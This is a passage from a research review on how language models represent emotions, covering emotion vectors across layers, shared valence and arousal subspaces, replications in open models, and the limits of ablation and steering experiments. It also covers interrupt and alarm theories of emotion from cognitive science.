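Sofroniew and colleagues tested what the vectors respond to at different depths by comparing prompts that differ in a single word or number. In one pair, a user says that married life has been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. At the word that differs, the "happy" scores diverge most in the early layers. Over the description of the party, the scores are almost the same in the early layers but still differ in the late layers.

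In another pair of prompts, the user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol or 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose. The "terrified" score doesn't clearly differ between the two in early layers, but in late layers it is higher for the overdose, especially at the last token before the reply. Similarly, an emotion's score is high in early layers whether the user claims or denies feeling it, but in late layers it drops nearly to zero when the user denies it.

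The early fear vector thus responds to frightening words, and the late one to frightening situations. The two are hard to tell apart when averaged over 1,200 stories, because frightening stories contain many frightening words. This may be why the arrangement looks stable across layers even though the information it reflects changes.

In Gemma 2 27B, the change is fairly abrupt. The similarity to layer 31 stays near 0.9 up to layer 21, rises over the next five layers, and reaches 0.999 in layers 27 to 34. Hollowell also used the model's output matrix to rank all 256,000 tokens by how much more likely each vector makes them, and checked where the emotion's own name fell. Its median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. So the vectors become clearly linked to the emotions' names at about the depth where their arrangement settles.

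Even at layer 31, the projection score is unreliable for single tokens. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 documents and found that for 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, blank space or a function word. Random directions peak on such tokens even more often, about two thirds of the time. Among the top documents, 148 contained the emotion's name, but the peak fell on the name in only nine. The passages around the peaks mostly fit the emotion, so the score is more reliable for passages than for single words.

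### A shared subspace

Reichman and colleagues looked for a subspace that all emotions share instead of a separate vector for each. They averaged the activations over each sentence of their synthetic corpus of emotional rewrites and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the same directions as PCA when the data's mean is subtracted first. Each sentence comes in several emotional versions, so emotion should be the main systematic difference. Topics also vary between sentences, however, so the leading directions may not be emotional. The evidence that they are is the order in which the emotions fall along them.

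In Llama 3.1 8B, this order changes little with depth. The average rank correlation between layers is 0.87 for the first direction, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third, where 1 means an identical order. Because the sign of an SVD direction is arbitrary, the researchers flipped signs where necessary to make the layers agree. With nine categories, flipping alone would produce an average correlation of almost 0.3 between random orders, far below the reported values. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with many more emotion labels, the correlations were 0.92, 0.74 and 0.73.

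Reichman and colleagues interpret the first direction as valence, the second as dominance or control, the third as approach versus avoidance and the fourth as arousal. These labels are loose, because the first two directions both have happiness and surprise at one end and fear at the other. In Claude, the second direction was arousal.

They then tested whether the subspace transfers to human-written text. Their eight datasets include tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The datasets cover English and five other languages, although the abstract gives the number as five. For each emotion, they compared the average activation in a dataset with the average in the synthetic sentences. The mean cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and whether the text was in English.

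Such values can be high for reasons unrelated to emotion, because activations for any two texts tend to point in similar directions unless one first subtracts the overall average. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.69 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.99 in Gemma 3 1B for twenty unrelated factual sentences. A more informative test would compare angry tweets with happy synthetic sentences and check that the similarity drops.

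Linear probes are a stricter test, and their results were modest. Using only the projection onto the synthetic subspace, they reached accuracies between 0.39 and 0.47 on the human-written texts. Random guessing among nine equally common emotions would give 0.11, but real datasets are unbalanced, and always choosing the most common label can do considerably better than that.

The researchers also checked whether distances between activations stay the same from one dataset to another. A distortion of 1 means they do, on average. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B came close, at 0.97 for English and 0.96 for other languages. The open model OLMo 2 had distortions of 1.46 and 1.35, and in its instruction-tuned version about half the layers exceeded the threshold for high distortion. Yet probes on that version did as well as on any other model (0.47 for English), so the directions can carry over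 to new text even when the distances between emotions change.

Finally, Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to steer within the subspace. At selected layers, it takes the activation's coordinates along the top 40 directions, computes a shift and adds it to the residual stream. The network is trained to make the model name a chosen emotion while keeping the final state close to the original. In Llama, this raised the share of English texts that the model assigned to the target emotion from 9% to 83%. The share rose from 22% to 99% for sadness but only from 21% to 58% for anger. Results for other languages were similar (8% to 84%).

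This result shows that changes within 40 dimensions can control which emotion the model names. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally arrives at its answer, because the network is trained directly on the emotion words and could learn to promote the word "sadness" through any change in those dimensions that works. Training the same network in a random 40-dimensional subspace would show how much the emotional directions contribute.

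### Which results hold in open models

Hollowell's study is the closest replication of the work on Claude. It used the same 171 emotions and the same prompts, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, and changed only the model that processes them, to Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 27B is a base model, yet its first component accounts for 26.7% of the variance, almost the same share as in Claude, so this kind of geometry does not require assistant training.

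Other groups changed more of the procedure. van der Ben and colleagues used the same emotions but only nine stories per emotion, and ran two models on both their own and each other's stories. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* used Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. The table compares the correlations with valence and arousal.

| Study | Model | Texts | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
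| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | Stories by Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Stories by Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Stories by Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
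| *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The first two rows come from a layer the researchers fixed beforehand, while the others give the best layer, which favours them. The last row uses the model's own ratings of the emotion words instead of human ones, and its arousal figure is for the best single component. Despite these differences, every study found a valence axis.

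Arousal is much less robust. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, it depended more on who wrote the stories than on which model processed them. It also depends on the number of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved away from the second component in two out of three cases, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In Gemma 2 27B, arousal settles on the second component only from layer 27 onward. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, although the figure at layer 31 is almost the same as Claude's.

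*Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* recovered arousal by combining several components, which raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.87. But a regression on several components can fit 27 points well by chance. In the paper's more informative test, on 44,728 English words, the valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.71 and the arousal axis at only 0.23. The paper suggests this may be because single words contain little information about arousal. Steering along the arousal axis did change how excited the generated text was, with little effect on its pleasantness.

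Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the extraction on Llama 3.1 8B using 205,200 stories that Llama wrote. In 9 of 12 scenarios that imply an emotion, the vector for the intended emotion scored highest. Changing a number in a prompt, such as a dose, moved the scores in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. Hong calls these scores cosine similarities, but some reach 2.0 and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so they are probably projections. The steering result did not replicate. Vectors that made Claude prefer an activity slightly lowered Llama's preference for it. This may be because Hong steered at a single layer, or because of differences in safety training, which is Hong's explanation.

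Jeong reports another failure. In small models, from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, no pair of opposite emotions had vectors with a negative cosine, and Jeong concludes that the Claude method does not transfer directly to models of this size. However, Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over emotions. This difference alone could explain the result. Suppose the vectors for happiness and sadness share a component of length 2 for "emotional rather than neutral", and differ only in a valence component of +1 or −1. Their cosine is then

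$$\frac{2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{5}} = 0.6$$

Subtracting the average of the two vectors removes the shared component and leaves +1 and −1, with a cosine of −1. So the model in which Jeong found a cosine of 0.32 between happiness and sadness could still have a good valence axis.

The apparent depth also depends on the method. Jeong found that vectors for different emotions were most distinct in the middle of the model, but tested only four layers of one 24-layer model before using the middle layer for all the other models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models and found that the vectors were most distinct between 25% and 58% of the way through, depending on the model. Hollowell measured stability rather than distinctness, and found that the geometry in Gemma 2 27B was most stable roughly 60% to 75% of the way through.

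A clear geometry also doesn't show that a model relies on it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. The eight projection scores were enough to classify tweets as positive or negative with 89% to 91% accuracy. But removing all eight directions at one layer lowered the models' accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points more than a random change of the same size did, and on film reviews the difference was not statistically reliable. The models may use other directions for sentiment, or later layers may recompute the removed information.

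### Straight directions and curved arrangements

All these methods assume that an emotion corresponds to a straight direction. Choi and Weber tested this assumption in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They used the accuracy of their pairwise classifiers as the distance between two emotions, then placed the emotions on a plane to preserve these distances as closely as possible. The emotions formed a rough V, with neutral text at the tip, pleasant emotions on one arm and unpleasant emotions on the other. Some psychologists describe human emotions with the same shape, because strong feelings of either kind tend to involve more arousal. The positions matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

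Choi and Weber then measured the distance between emotions along chains of close neighbours, which can straighten out a curve. A single dimension captured more of the structure with these distances than with direct ones. They describe the nonlinearity as modest and conclude that a linear description is a good approximation.

They also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma, where the maximum possible is 19. This is surprising given the claim of a low-dimensional subspace, but their measure of distance probably contributes to it. If a classifier can tell almost every pair of emotions apart with an accuracy above 0.9, all emotions look about equally distant, and equally distant points span the maximum number of dimensions.

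Even if emotions lie on a circle or a V within a plane, each can still have its own direction, which a projection score can measure. The curve matters when steering from one emotion to another. Halfway along the straight line from anger to joy, the activation has neutral valence but high arousal, so it differs from the activation for neutral text, which lies at the tip of the V. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) trained a circular structure into text embeddings and found that this made emotions harder to tell apart.

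Linear directions may not capture a character's lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect it, but the results on natural text were messy. They suggest that any representation of such a mood is either nonlinear or implicit in information that attention heads can retrieve from earlier tokens.

### What the layers add

In these studies, "distributed" means that differences between emotions are readable at most layers and that their arrangement there is similar. The structure of a transformer accounts for some of this. Because the residual stream is a sum and the extraction consists of averaging and subtracting, an emotion vector before the neutral-text step is also a sum:

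$$v_e^{(L)} = v_e^{(0)} + \sum_{c} \left(\bar{c}_e - \bar{c}\right)$$

Here $v_e^{(0)}$ comes from the words of the stories alone, and the sum runs over all heads and neurons before layer $L$. $\bar{c}_e$ is component $c$'s average output for emotion $e$, and $\bar{c}$ is its average output across all emotions. If components after layer 5 wrote nothing specific to any emotion, the vectors in all later layers would be identical, so we would expect high stability whether later layers do a lot of emotion processing or none.

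The length of the vectors is more informative, since a vector that layers merely pass on keeps its length. In Gemma 2 27B, the average length of the emotion vectors grows almost continuously with depth and is greatest at the last layer, so later layers add something that differs between emotions. But they may largely amplify differences that were already there, since the residual stream as a whole is about twenty times as long at layer 31 as after the first layer. The late appearance of arousal and the experiments with negation and doses are better evidence that later layers compute something new.

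The results of van der Ben and colleagues are hard to fit into this picture. In Apertus-8B with its own stories, the valence directions of any two layers had a cosine of at most 0.49, although the overall arrangement was nearly constant across the last ten layers. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream's content, so their directions should be nearly parallel, as Wang and colleagues found in the deeper layers of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise could explain the low cosines, since there were only nine stories per emotion, and van der Ben and colleagues consider this possibility.

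Extracting an emotion vector also doesn't show how many components write it. The equation suggests a way to find out, because the runs that produce the vector also contain the average contribution of every head and neuron to it. Wang and colleagues ranked components in a similar way, but for six emotions named in an instruction. Ranking them for vectors extracted from stories would show whether a few components in each layer account for most of a vector.

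## What ablation and steering can show about location

The neuron studies and the direction studies can both be right. An emotion direction reflects the combined output of many components, and the same output can come from a few large contributions or thousands of small ones. Ablation and steering can help distinguish these cases, but most of their results have more than one explanation.

### One direction, any number of writers

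Let $D_e$ be an emotion vector before any scaling or correction for neutral text, and let $v_e$ be the same vector scaled to length one. Since $D_e$ is a sum over components, its length splits into one contribution per component:

$$\lVert D_e \rVert = D_e \cdot v_e = \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = (\bar{o}_{i,e} - \bar{o}_i) \cdot v_e$$

Here $\bar{o}_{i,e}$ is the average output of component $i$ on texts with emotion $e$, and $\bar{o}_i$ is its average over all emotions. The sum runs over every head and neuron in the earlier layers, plus the initial token vectors. For a neuron with write vector $w_j$, the contribution is the change in its average activation times $w_j \cdot v_e$. Unlike the ranking by Wang and colleagues, these contributions leave out activity that is the same under every emotion.

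Emotion directions usually have a non-zero value in every dimension, which can give the impression that much of the model must have written them. But one neuron is enough. Suppose the stream has four dimensions and a neuron's write vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its activation averages 6 on angry texts and 2 over all texts, and no other component responds to anger. The difference between the two averages is

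$$(6 - 2) \times (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (2, -2, 2, 2)$$

A single neuron wrote all four values, and none of them is zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, a write vector has 3,072 entries, and nothing in particular about training would make any of them exactly zero. Two neurons can also produce a vector with only one non-zero value. If one adds (1, 3, 0, 0) and the other adds (1, −3, 0, 0), the result is (2, 0, 0, 0).

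### An effective number of contributors

A simple way to describe how concentrated the contributions are is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

For contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1, this gives 10²/36, or about 2.8, so the signal is about as concentrated as if just under three components contributed equally. For 100 equal contributions of size $c$, it gives $(100c)^2/(100c^2) = 100$.

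$N_{\text{eff}}$ can be small even when many weak components together carry much of the signal. If one neuron contributes 50 and 500 others contribute 0.1 each, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4, yet removing the four largest contributors would leave almost half of the signal. It is therefore best to report $N_{\text{eff}}$ alongside a curve showing how much signal remains as one removes more components.

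The formula also fails when contributions have opposite signs. With two more components that contribute −4 each, the first example has a total of 2 and an effective number of 4/68, or 0.06, which makes no sense. One remedy is to calculate the number separately for positive and negative contributions, which gives 2.8 for the positive ones and 2 for the negative ones. Such opposition may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, consecutive layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They did not study emotion directions specifically.

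The neuron ablations by Wang and colleagues in Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough estimate of the effective number of neurons for each emotion. If the neurons added together at each increase in ablation size count equally, that number is about 28 per layer for disgust and 74 for fear, with the other four emotions in between. If the model's 28 layers are also equally important, the total is about 800 to 2,100 of its 530,432 neurons.

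This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Treating neurons within a step as equal makes it too high, while leaving out those below the top 512 probably makes it too low. The losses also include activity that is not specific to an emotion and effects on later layers. If the estimate is roughly right, both accounts are partly correct, because less than half a percent of the neurons would account for most of the measured loss, but that would still be many hundreds of neurons.

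### When ablation damages the model in general

Accuracy on disgust may fall after an ablation because the ablated neurons represented disgust, or because the ablation disrupted the model in some other way. The second explanation is more likely when the ablation sets a neuron to a value it rarely takes.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale. For a pair of contrasting prompts, 1 is the component's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite prompt, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 before an angry reply and 5 before a happy one, and its write vector has an alignment of 0.4 with the anger direction:

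| Replacement | Activation | Loss in anger score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value from the happy run | 5 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 2.8 | −6 |

Only 0.8 points of the score distinguish anger from happiness, but zeroing the neuron removes 3.5 times as much. Most of what it removes is a constant that later layers receive for both emotions and may have come to depend on during training. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, effects changed almost linearly between 1 and −1 but levelled off beyond that, so a result at −6 is hard to interpret.

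Mean ablation keeps the neuron closer to its usual range, but the result depends on which texts go into the average. An average over angry replies would remove almost nothing. An average over encyclopedia articles might change the neuron's activity because the type of text is different. For emotional expression, the best replacement is probably the neuron's average activation for the same event under the other emotions. Wang and colleagues had the runs needed to compute this but used zero. Tak and colleagues and Zhao, Schuller and Sisman also used zero.

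Random controls help rule out general damage, but ablating a random set of the same size may disturb the model too little for a fair comparison. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls in a study of attention heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the heads of interest in layer depth, loss of performance and change in the model's output. A comparable control for emotion would use neurons whose ablation disturbs the model as much as ablating the emotion neurons does.

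### When removing a component changes nothing

Suppose two neurons each contribute 3 points to the anger score, and the reply sounds angry as long as the score is above 2. Removing either neuron leaves a score of 3 and an angry reply, so ablating one neuron at a time can miss the contribution of both. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and the reply no longer sounds angry. Both neurons were active before the ablation, so this is redundancy rather than compensation, in which another component changes its output after the ablation.

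McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a model with 7 billion parameters partly compensated when a layer was ablated. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of its preferred answer. For each layer, they measured how much its own output raised this logit and how much the logit fell when they replaced that output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the layer's own contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since the ablation also deprives later layers of input.

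After McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

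Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Perhaps 30% of it came from the model's normalization step, which divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ drops to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger:

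$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has responded to the ablation. The ratio also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, zeroing the output raised the ratio above 1 on all of the tokens where the head mattered most. Mean ablation did so on 98.75% of these tokens, and substituting outputs from other texts did so on 90.66%.

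Gong and colleagues show how large the hidden effects can be in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are known to write the correct name. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

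### Repair or a constant counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is usually something the model does all the time. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a signal, and a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts 40% of what the first one adds, leaving a total of 6. If the first neuron is removed, the counterweight has nothing to subtract and the total falls to 0. The loss is 6 instead of 10, but nothing has switched on in response to the damage.

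To test whether later components act as backups or counterweights, the researchers asked four models whether factual statements were true and changed the main signal step by step. A backup that switches on should have no extra effect until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight's effect should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the change, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the effects at three signal strengths predicted those at intermediate strengths fairly well. The proportion of counterweights is not representative of later components in general, because the researchers selected components that write words related to truth or falsity.

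This contradicts Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Normalization also accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. However, the two studies used different tasks and definitions, and a true-or-false question may be a cleaner case than ordinary text. Patrawala and colleagues found similar compensation between consecutive layers. The more of a layer's output they added to the next layer's input, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed it. When they removed the first layer's output, the next layer sometimes added output in the missing direction.

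With a counterweight, the loss of 6 after ablation correctly measures how much the signal depends on the first neuron, and the neuron's direct contribution of 10 overstates it. If the neuron instead has a complete backup, the loss is zero, which shows that the model can do without the neuron but not that the neuron contributed nothing before the ablation.

Lee and colleagues suggested that some masks had no effect because other neurons compensated. The self-repair studies make this more plausible, but they concern facts, names and ordinary next-word prediction rather than emotion. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether models repair their internal features as well as their output scores. The explanation also needs independent evidence, because if every missing effect counts as compensation, no ablation result could count against the existence of emotion neurons.

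A method from Gong and colleagues could test whether other components compensate for the ones removed. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining component before and after removing the main ones, and look for components whose effect has grown. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a known backup head above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. One could apply the same test to the disgust neurons in Llama 3.1 70B, where masking had almost no effect, by looking for other neurons whose ablation has a larger effect once the disgust neurons are masked. Finding none would be evidence against compensation.

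### Selective neurons that do little

A neuron can distinguish emotions perfectly and still be irrelevant to what the model does. Suppose one neuron always has an activation of 0.02 on angry texts and 0.01 on others, so its AUROC is 1. A second neuron averages 6 on angry texts and 5 on others, but varies so much that its AUROC is only 0.7. If both have an alignment of 0.5 with the anger direction, the first contributes 0.005 to the difference between angry and other texts along that direction, and the second contributes 0.5. Ranking by selectivity would put the first neuron higher, even though the second contributes a hundred times as much.

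Work on image recognition found this problem earlier. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity for a class of images was a poor guide to how much the network depended on that unit. Ahmad and colleagues examined a more recent example in language models, the components that write truth-related words. Some had no effect on the model's verdict, and others worked against it.

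Reichman and colleagues interpret their 75% figure as support for constructionism, the view in neuroscience that emotions arise from widely distributed, general-purpose processes rather than dedicated regions. But a model could have emotion-selective neurons throughout and use only a small fraction of them.

Finding where information is located also doesn't tell us where to intervene. If an early layer writes fear into the stream and no component reads it until layer 25, steering at layer 20 would work well, even though no component in layer 20 is involved with fear. Hase and colleagues found a related mismatch for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). How strongly a layer seemed to be involved in recalling a fact barely predicted whether editing that layer would successfully change the fact.

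### What successful steering leaves open

If adding a direction to the residual stream makes the replies angry, later layers must respond to it. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it writes an angry reply without steering.

One reason is that steering can push a score far outside its normal range. Suppose the anger score is normally 2 in calm replies and 3 in angry ones, and later layers respond to the direction only above 6. Adding 8 produces anger, but the normal difference of 1 has no effect, so the model's usual angry replies must depend on something else. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs high strengths because the next layer removes part of the added vector. They did not test this, but if true, it would be another way strong steering differs from normal processing.

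A second problem is that a trained intervention, such as the steering network Reichman and colleagues used, can act along a direction that the model never uses to represent the emotion. Suppose later layers respond to $0.6a + 0.8b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positions along two directions in the stream. In normal text, anger raises $a$ from 0 to 5 and leaves $b$ at 0, so the response is 3. Raising only $b$, from 0 to 4, produces a response of 3.2, so training for the most effective change could select $b$. Directions computed from average activations are safer in this respect because the activations do differ along them.

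Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. One can set the projection score to its average $\bar{s}$ and leave the rest of the stream unchanged:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot v_e - \bar{s})\,v_e$$

If the model still writes angrily after the anger direction is ablated, the direction is not necessary for angry writing. Khan and colleagues ablated at only one layer, but it is best to ablate at every layer, since later layers may otherwise write the signal back.

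### What defenders of localization can reply

A proponent of localization can accept these points and still argue that the best experiments already address many of them. In the speech models that Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tested, the best masks mainly affected the target emotion. General damage is unlikely to explain such a specific loss, even with zero ablation. The ablation also changed the models' answers, which rules out a signal that is readable but unused.

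Enhancing a neuron's activity provides evidence that ablation cannot, because backup components that compensate for the neuron's loss don't hide the effect of making it more active. Other components could counteract the increase, in which case the experiment would understate the neuron's influence. Self-repair also strengthens the case for localization in one respect, because a large effect from ablation despite compensation suggests that the removed components mattered a great deal.

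Ahmad and colleagues found a clear case of localization outside emotion. In each of the four models they studied, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. If judging truth can depend this heavily on so few neurons, expressing disgust might too. However, choosing between "true" and "false" is much simpler than writing a paragraph in a disgusted tone, and almost half of the preference remained after the researchers reversed the signal in those neurons.

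The reply convincingly defends the claim that small sets of neurons matter for particular emotions, but it does not show that a given set is the only one. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues found largely different sets for different languages, as one would expect if several hundred neurons carry an emotion and each selection finds some of them.

### An experiment that could decide

To find out how concentrated an emotion is, one would have to compare components and directions in the same model:

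1. Compute emotion directions at every layer of one open model, using texts that do not name the emotions.
2. Rank all heads and neurons by their contribution $c_i$, and calculate the effective number of contributors.
3. On a second dataset with different authors, replace the top-ranked activations with their averages under other emotions. Start with about ten components and increase the number to several percent of the model.
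4. At each step, have raters judge the tone of the model's replies without knowing which version wrote them. Also measure emotion recognition, fluency and performance on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.
5. Repeat this with the components for other emotions, and with random components that match the selected ones in layer, activity and overall disturbance.
6. Remove the emotion direction itself at every layer and take the same measurements.

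The last step is the baseline for the others. Suppose removing the anger direction lowers the share of angry replies from 95% to 20%. If removing 50 neurons lowers it to 25% and leaves fluency and arithmetic intact, anger is localized in terms of the number of components. If the share falls gradually and reaches 25% only after several thousand neurons are removed, anger is distributed. If removing the direction has no effect, the model doesn't need that direction for its angry tone, and counting the components that write to it would not locate emotional expression.

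If removing the components had a small effect but removing the direction had a large one, the result would be ambiguous, because backup components might have restored the signal. Researchers could then use Gong and colleagues' method to look for these backups and remove them too. Tests of tone and recognition could also give different answers, for example if a few neurons are enough to label anger but thousands contribute to writing angrily.

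None of the emotion studies discussed so far includes all of these steps. The table compares three that ablated selected neurons.

| Study | Separate data for ablation | Random components | Components for other emotions | Outcome after ablation | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Recognition | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Projection score | No |
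| Zhao, Schuller and Sisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recognition (speech) | No |

Wang and colleagues come closest to the experiment for written expression, because they ranked components by their contribution to a direction and tested those components on new events. They could complete much of the experiment mainly by rating the ablated model's replies and repeating the test with the direction removed.

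## What theories of emotion mean by global modulation

Several theories define an emotion as a change that alters much of a system at once, including what it attends to, what it remembers and which goal it pursues. Even an exact count of the neurons and heads that write an emotion signal would not show how many of these processes the signal affects. Psychologists and AI researchers developed the theories from the 1960s onward, mostly to explain how a mind with many goals and little time copes with a world it can only partly predict. The theories are about control more than feelings, so one can apply them to a system without deciding whether it feels anything.

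### Interrupting the current goal

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, started from a mind that does roughly one thing at a time under the control of a hierarchy of goals. A person walking to the 1400 block, for example, repeats two smaller programs, one for walking a block and one for crossing an intersection. Such a mind can serve several goals without emotion by queuing them or by testing each possible action against several criteria, as a chess program does when it weighs the safety of its pieces against control of the centre.

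A queue fails when a goal has a deadline. The walker can postpone lunch until the walk is over, but not getting out of the way of a car. Simon therefore added an interrupt system and identified emotion with its operation. A noticing process runs almost continuously alongside the current program and can set that program aside when something urgent comes up. There are three kinds of trigger:

- uncertain events in the environment, such as a loud noise that warns of danger
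- bodily needs, such as hunger that has passed a threshold
- associations in memory, such as a thought that arouses anxiety

The response can be a long series of actions rather than just a startle, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft. Afterwards, the earlier program may resume or lapse.

In Simon's interpretation of the brain research of the time, a sudden intense stimulus interrupts the process that manages the goal hierarchy, and new goals replace the current ones. This interrupt changes attention, learning and action only indirectly, because they depend on which goals are in control. The interrupt is brief, but the program for the new goals can run for a long time. If the stimulus is both intense and persistent, it keeps interrupting the response it triggered, and behaviour becomes disorganized.

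The theory doesn't depend on where the mechanism sits. The noticing process doesn't need its own hardware, because a single processor could switch between noticing and the current task quickly enough to do both. Simon concedes that the theory probably doesn't explain intense aesthetic emotion, such as a response to music, where nothing urgent has interrupted the listener.

### Alarms

*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) also treats emotion as a disturbance, but one that arises between motives. When one motive is fulfilled or violated, in reality or in imagination, this can disturb the processes that other motives have started. On this view, understanding emotions requires studying the architecture of the whole mind.

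Sloman complained in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004) that many readers had taken the 1981 paper to claim that intelligence requires emotions. Its actual claim was that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs mechanisms that detect urgent needs and interrupt or modulate other processes. Those mechanisms make emotional states possible as a side effect. So a robot could need the mechanisms without needing the emotions, which can interfere with sensible decisions.

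Sloman calls one such mechanism an alarm. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) describes an architecture that combines one or more global alarm systems with reactive mechanisms, deliberative mechanisms that compare possible plans, and "meta-management", which monitors and controls the mind's own processes. As Sloman later described it, an alarm is a fast central mechanism that responds to patterns. It takes input from many components, sends output to many others, and can reorganize the whole system very quickly. Fast processes are often relatively stupid, so an alarm might react to a stick as if it were a snake. An architecture can also have several alarms, which produce different emotions depending on where their inputs come from and where their outputs go.

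Sloman describes emotions as states that arise from interactions between mechanisms. The alarm is a distinct part of the architecture, but it is not the emotion itself. Similarly, a fire alarm is a small box on one wall, while the evacuation it starts involves everyone in the building.

Some emotions last longer than an alarm. Sloman treats grief and jealousy as long-term dispositions that may lie dormant most of the time. Grief surfaces when something reminds the person of the loss or when other demands on attention subside. Slower mechanisms, which are easier to suppress, can produce these emotions.

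He also warns against defining emotion too broadly. If every goal and preference counts as an emotion, it is trivially true that intelligent action requires emotion. A general preference for saving effort influences many of a person's decisions, but it is very different from fear of a stampeding herd, so influencing many decisions is not enough to make a state an emotion.

### Signals that put the system into a mode

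An interrupt explains how a new goal displaces an old one, but not what keeps the system focused on the new goal. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) tried to explain both in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*. They describe the mind as a hierarchy of largely independent processors with something like an operating system at the top. Some signals between processors are propositional, meaning that they have internal structure and carry information, such as that the back door has opened. Emotion signals have no such structure and don't refer to anything. They spread through the whole system and act purely as causes, as hormones do, switching some processors on and others off.

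In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's example, someone watching television alone in a house hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing, prepares the person to escape or respond, and leaves them wary for a while. The operating system does not have to work out an appropriate action first. Oatley and Johnson-Laird call the resulting state an emotion mode and propose five basic ones. The system enters a mode when its estimate of a plan's likely success changes.

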